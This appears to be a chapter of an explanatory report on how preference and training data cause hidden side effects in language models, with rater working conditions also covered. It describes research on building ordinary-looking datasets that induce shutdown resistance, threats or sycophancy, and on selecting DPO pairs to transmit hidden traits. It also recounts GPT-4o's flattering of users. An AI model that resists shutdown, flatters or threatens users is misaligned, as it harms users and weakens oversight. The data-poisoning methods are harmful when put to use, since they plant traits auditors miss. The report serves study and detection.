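The method predicted the direction of three of the four changes, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a small rise, but the rate collapsed. Unlike a developer, the researchers knew which preference to ask about and could report the best result after trying several strengths for the added activations. Every example in these datasets came from a biased model, whereas a real dataset would mix such examples with others.

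GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones do better. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 datasets of plain examples, most containing about 150. Training a small Qwen3 model on any one of these datasets makes it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. Most searches favoured ordinary-looking datasets whose effects were hard to guess. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

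The researchers asked people who work in machine learning to read some of the datasets and pick from the list of eight behaviours the one that each dataset would cause. They analysed 168 guesses by 21 people about 64 datasets and gave the same task to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so the table scores the guesses in two ways.

| Auditor | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the intended behaviour |
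|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86 per cent overstates how well the model understood the data, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of these datasets happened to cause. The people were not careless, since they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an obvious test case.

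Across the whole collection, three language models each chose from the list of eight, and all three missed the intended behaviour in 20 per cent of datasets. Another model, which had no list but could make four guesses per dataset, missed it in 19 per cent. A dataset can therefore pass inspection by several strong models and still change behaviour. Because the searches selected for datasets that are hard to read, these rates do not show how often an auditor would miss a side effect in ordinary data.

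Ye and colleagues also trained five models other than the small one used in the search, and 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five. The share fell to 53 per cent among datasets whose effects all three language models had failed to predict. Some effects were small, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

### Traits that no single pair shows

Preference data can carry hidden traits too, even if nobody wrote the responses with the trait in mind. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, do this by selecting pairs from an ordinary dataset. They describe the trait in an instruction $s$, such as "always respond in Spanish", and measure how much the instruction changes the model's preference for the chosen response:

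$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(y_w \mid x, s)}{P(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_l \mid x, s)}{P(y_l \mid x)}$$

They keep the pairs with the highest scores and train on them without the instruction. Here is an invented example in which both responses are in English:

| Response | Log-probability without instruction | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50.0 | −52.0 | −2.0 |
| Rejected | −60.0 | −63.5 | −3.5 |

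The instruction makes both responses less likely, but it lowers the rejected one's likelihood more, so the score is −2.0 − (−3.5) = 1.5. A reader would see two English answers and no reference to Spanish. Like the instruction, DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Over many selected pairs, a model can therefore reduce the loss by behaving as if it had been given the instruction.

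In the experiments, models trained on such subsets answered in a language absent from the data, preferred a particular animal, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026) explain in MIT lecture notes of the same title that the researchers first filtered out examples directly related to the trait. They attribute the effect to many weak correlations that add up.

Suppose, for example, that the chosen response leans slightly towards a trait in 52 per cent of pairs and the rejected response does in the other 48 per cent. One pair reveals almost nothing about the imbalance. Across 10,000 pairs, however, the chosen response leans towards the trait about 5,200 times, which is 200 more than an even split and four times the standard deviation expected from chance. Training adds up these small differences, but a reader who judges each pair separately does not see the total.

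The selected subsets also worked on models other than the one that scored the pairs. By contrast, Anthropic found that number sequences did not reliably pass on an animal preference from one model to another when the two had different starting points. Ye and colleagues applied the same selection method to plain examples and got usable datasets for only four of their eight behaviours. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that preference data offer more varied directions to select from.

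These researchers chose pairs to instill a trait, so their results do not show how often this happens by accident. But a filter for quality or margin also selects a subset, and that selection could correlate weakly with traits nobody considered.

A method that uses the whole dataset can recover some of these traits. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the instruction that best explains the data. They freeze the model, replace its system prompt with a list of adjustable numbers, and tune these numbers to lower the training loss. They then ask the model to state its system prompt in words, and build the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that fit the data best.

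Hu and colleagues' search recovered text that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on plain examples of number sequences from models told to love an animal. An alternative method, in which GPT-5.4 mini read examples and proposed prompts, never named the right animal. One of its best proposals for the cat data described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". Hu and colleagues then used the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to build subsets of Tulu 2.5, a real preference dataset, that made models sycophantic or misaligned. The search also recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from these pairs, even when a different model had scored them.

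The search sometimes found a trait in number sequences, but the trait had no effect on the model trained on them. Changes to the training method could make the trait appear in the model, so such a finding is not simply a false alarm.

### What checking pairs one at a time can guarantee

Checking each pair can guarantee properties of the pairs themselves, if the check is accurate. For example, a developer can make sure that no chosen response contains a banned phrase, or that every chosen program passes its tests. This is useful when the unwanted behaviour appears in a few identifiable places. In Bhalla and colleagues' formatting experiments, filtering out tokens was among the most effective remedies.

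But removing every visible example of a behaviour from the preference data may not stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues searched Dolci's preference data for text patterns typical of questionable fan fiction and removed the matching pairs. DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such fiction. They found many more examples of it in the SFT data and suggest that DPO on related pairs, such as other fan fiction, strengthened what the model had already learned there.

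Reading each pair more carefully would not solve the problem of weak correlations either, because the information is in the dataset as a whole. To rule out a particular side effect, a developer has to train on the finished dataset and test for that behaviour. A trial run with a small adapter, a set of added parameters that developers often train in place of the full model, could miss an effect that appears in a larger run. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that, with preference pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' score, the trait transferred more strongly as the adapter's rank, and so its size, increased.

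Such tests also cover only the behaviours that someone thinks to measure. The search by Hu and colleagues can suggest a trait without being given a list of candidates, but they tested it on datasets that each had one trait planted throughout. An ordinary preference dataset may contain many weaker traits at once.

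## Evidence from deployed systems and from raters at work

Daily use of a product can reveal side effects that its developers' tests missed. The evidence comes from companies' accounts of failures, leaked instructions for raters, interviews, and surveys. It is less controlled than evidence from training experiments because companies change several things at once and outsiders see only part of the process.

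### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

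OpenAI trains such updates with SFT, then with reinforcement learning that combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model uses memory and included fresher data.

A thumbs-up contains less information than a preference label from a trained rater. The user sees one response, has no rubric and may be approving of its accuracy, its tone or its praise for the user. People also ask questions because they do not know the answer, so they often cannot tell whether a confident reply is true. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

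OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank response scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, and that each of two changes adds 0.12 to the flattering response's score. The frank response still leads by 0.08 after either change alone, but the flattering response leads by 0.04 after both.

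OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The company released the update because of positive signals from users, despite testers' doubts. But its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The company also trained the model on these ratings, so it judged the training partly by the signal it had trained on. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trials.

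OpenAI reports the sequence of events, the added reward and the test results as fact, but is more tentative about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

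Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, so the reward's share of the effect is unknown. The shorter account also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so the April change was a new or stronger use of user feedback, not its first use. Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters favour agreement makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it cannot show which change was decisive.

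OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even subtle updates. In the shorter account, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses. This could penalise advice that users later regret, but it could miss false answers that users remain satisfied with for years.

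### A verbal habit traced to a reward

The shorter account also promised users a choice of personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", later led several models to mention goblins and gremlins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but OpenAI and its users noticed a larger one with GPT-5.4.

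The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. The personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

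This comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the response. A response that uses the word "goblin" may also be more playful in other ways, so it may have scored higher for its playfulness and not for the word itself. The model could learn the word in either case, much as it could learn "rather than" from responses that raters chose for their precision.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures increased during training in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The company suggests that the habit also passed between stages of training, because responses containing the words entered the SFT data and training on them made the habit stronger. It found many such responses in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though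 OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. Even the word filter required some judgement, because the habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

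This explanation has better support than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI examined the reward's scores directly and tracked the habit during training. However, OpenAI again did not report retraining the model without the suspected reward. The habit was also unusually easy to investigate because a program can count mentions of goblins, while sycophancy has no comparable list of words to count.

### Who rates responses and by what criteria

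Ratings come from contractors as well as from users' clicks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. Writing the summary first may help with instruction-following because the rater has to interpret the request before a persuasive response can influence that interpretation.

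In one of the guides, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives accurate and helpful assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other material tells contractors to discourage sycophancy and responses in which ChatGPT presents itself as human-like. Raters must therefore decide when warmth becomes flattery. If the final rating combines these qualities, a warm tone could compensate for a small error, as helpfulness did in the Berlin Wall example.

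OpenAI told Cox that a model removes personal information from conversations before contractors see them, but acknowledged that some can still get through. The company also warns in its description of the model that it can remove too much. Removing information protects users, but it could leave a rater without a detail needed to check the answer, such as which place a legal question is about.

Other contractors work through companies that supply raters to AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor, one such company, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, who use detailed rubrics to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs. A contributor to The Spinoff was paid US$350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding, which included guides to rating accuracy, instruction-following, writing style and safety. These criteria are close to those of the public datasets, but neither this list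 nor the ChatGPT guide, as reported, has a separate criterion for honesty as UltraFeedback defines it.

Nieman Lab describes a contractor for Outlier, another supplier of raters, who mostly works in 30-minute blocks and uses a rubric to rate real conversations. If a user asked for a cover letter, the contractor would check its grammar and tone, and whether it included the experience named in the job description. A letter with invented experience could pass this last check. The contractor would also need the applicant's CV to judge whether the letter was truthful.

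### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. It reported that they sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. That is a third of the time professional fact-checkers need for one biography. In three minutes, a rater can notice an answer's tone and format but may have to guess about most of its claims. Raters also check long chains of reasoning less carefully, because checking the final answer takes less time than checking every step.

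*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

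These figures do not show how common the problems are among raters in general. The organisers recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The sample also included search raters and content moderators, and the survey recorded workers' views of their accuracy without testing it. However, the respondents worked for 28 companies, so such complaints extend well beyond a single employer.

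GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, had allowed them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had changed this rule. Google now told raters not to skip specialist prompts, to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", and to note their lack of expertise.

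Suppose such a rater compares two answers about a drug, one with the correct dose and the other with a wrong dose but a clearer layout. The rater can judge only the layout, so they rate the second answer higher. Under the old rule, this rater would have supplied no label. A dataset that includes both periods would therefore mix two kinds of labels for specialist subjects, unless its developers used the notes to separate them.

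Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. If so, these ratings were not used as training labels, though they could still affect which model is judged better. Other GlobalLogic work was closer to training. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), a former rater describes rewriting AI responses and drafting detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

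Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic barred content moderators from asking one another too many questions while expecting them to be 97 per cent accurate. Questions between colleagues can expose an ambiguous guideline or correct a misunderstanding. They can also make raters' errors less independent, so some separation is sensible if a developer wants to combine several judgements. But an accuracy target encourages raters to give the answer the reviewer expects, which may be wrong. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for the working conditions.

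### Raters who use AI or choose at random

Some raters pass their work to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said people had been fired for this. One admitted to doing it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes from the project anyone it catches doing so.

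AI-generated labels are not necessarily worse than human ones, as the agreement check on UltraFeedback suggested, but they are a problem when the developer believes they are independent human judgements. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will agree, so the data will look reliable in an agreement check. The labels will also contain the chatbot's preferences.

Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks that raters finish very quickly. An internal document forbids AI detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern. These signs are most useful for written critiques. A rater who copies only a chatbot's choice between two responses, and waits a little before submitting it, leaves much less evidence. Dismissals therefore show that some raters use chatbots, but not what share of labels this affects.

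Another contractor, who has worked on models for various companies, told Cox they had either chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If ordinary raters pick the better response 80 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the labels come from random choices, the overall rate falls to 78.5 per cent. If the raters behind that 5 per cent instead use the same skill to pick the worse response, it falls to 77 per cent. Combining several raters' votes can reduce this scattered noise, but not a preference that many raters take from the same chatbot.

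### What laboratories disclose

Companies are more willing to confirm that people rate responses than to explain how they use the ratings. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors "help improve training data quality". In its accounts of GPT-4o, OpenAI names the kinds of reward signal it uses but not their weights. Open training reports give much more detail about selection. *Olmo 3* describes the rule behind many of its labels and the filters applied, and *Rufus-Air* gives the number of pairs before and after cleaning.

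The open reports are easier to examine partly because their pipelines rely little on newly hired raters. Readers cannot tell from a published filter how carefully the public data that passed through it was labelled. For commercial models, the missing information includes how much each signal counts, how many labels the developer rejects and how often experts confirm the rest.

Companies can publish measured effects without releasing their data. Google, for example, reported rates from before and after the small Gemini run that discouraged mentions of shortcuts. A similar comparison of GPT-4o trained with and without the reward from users' ratings would help show whether that reward was the main cause of the sycophancy or one of several.
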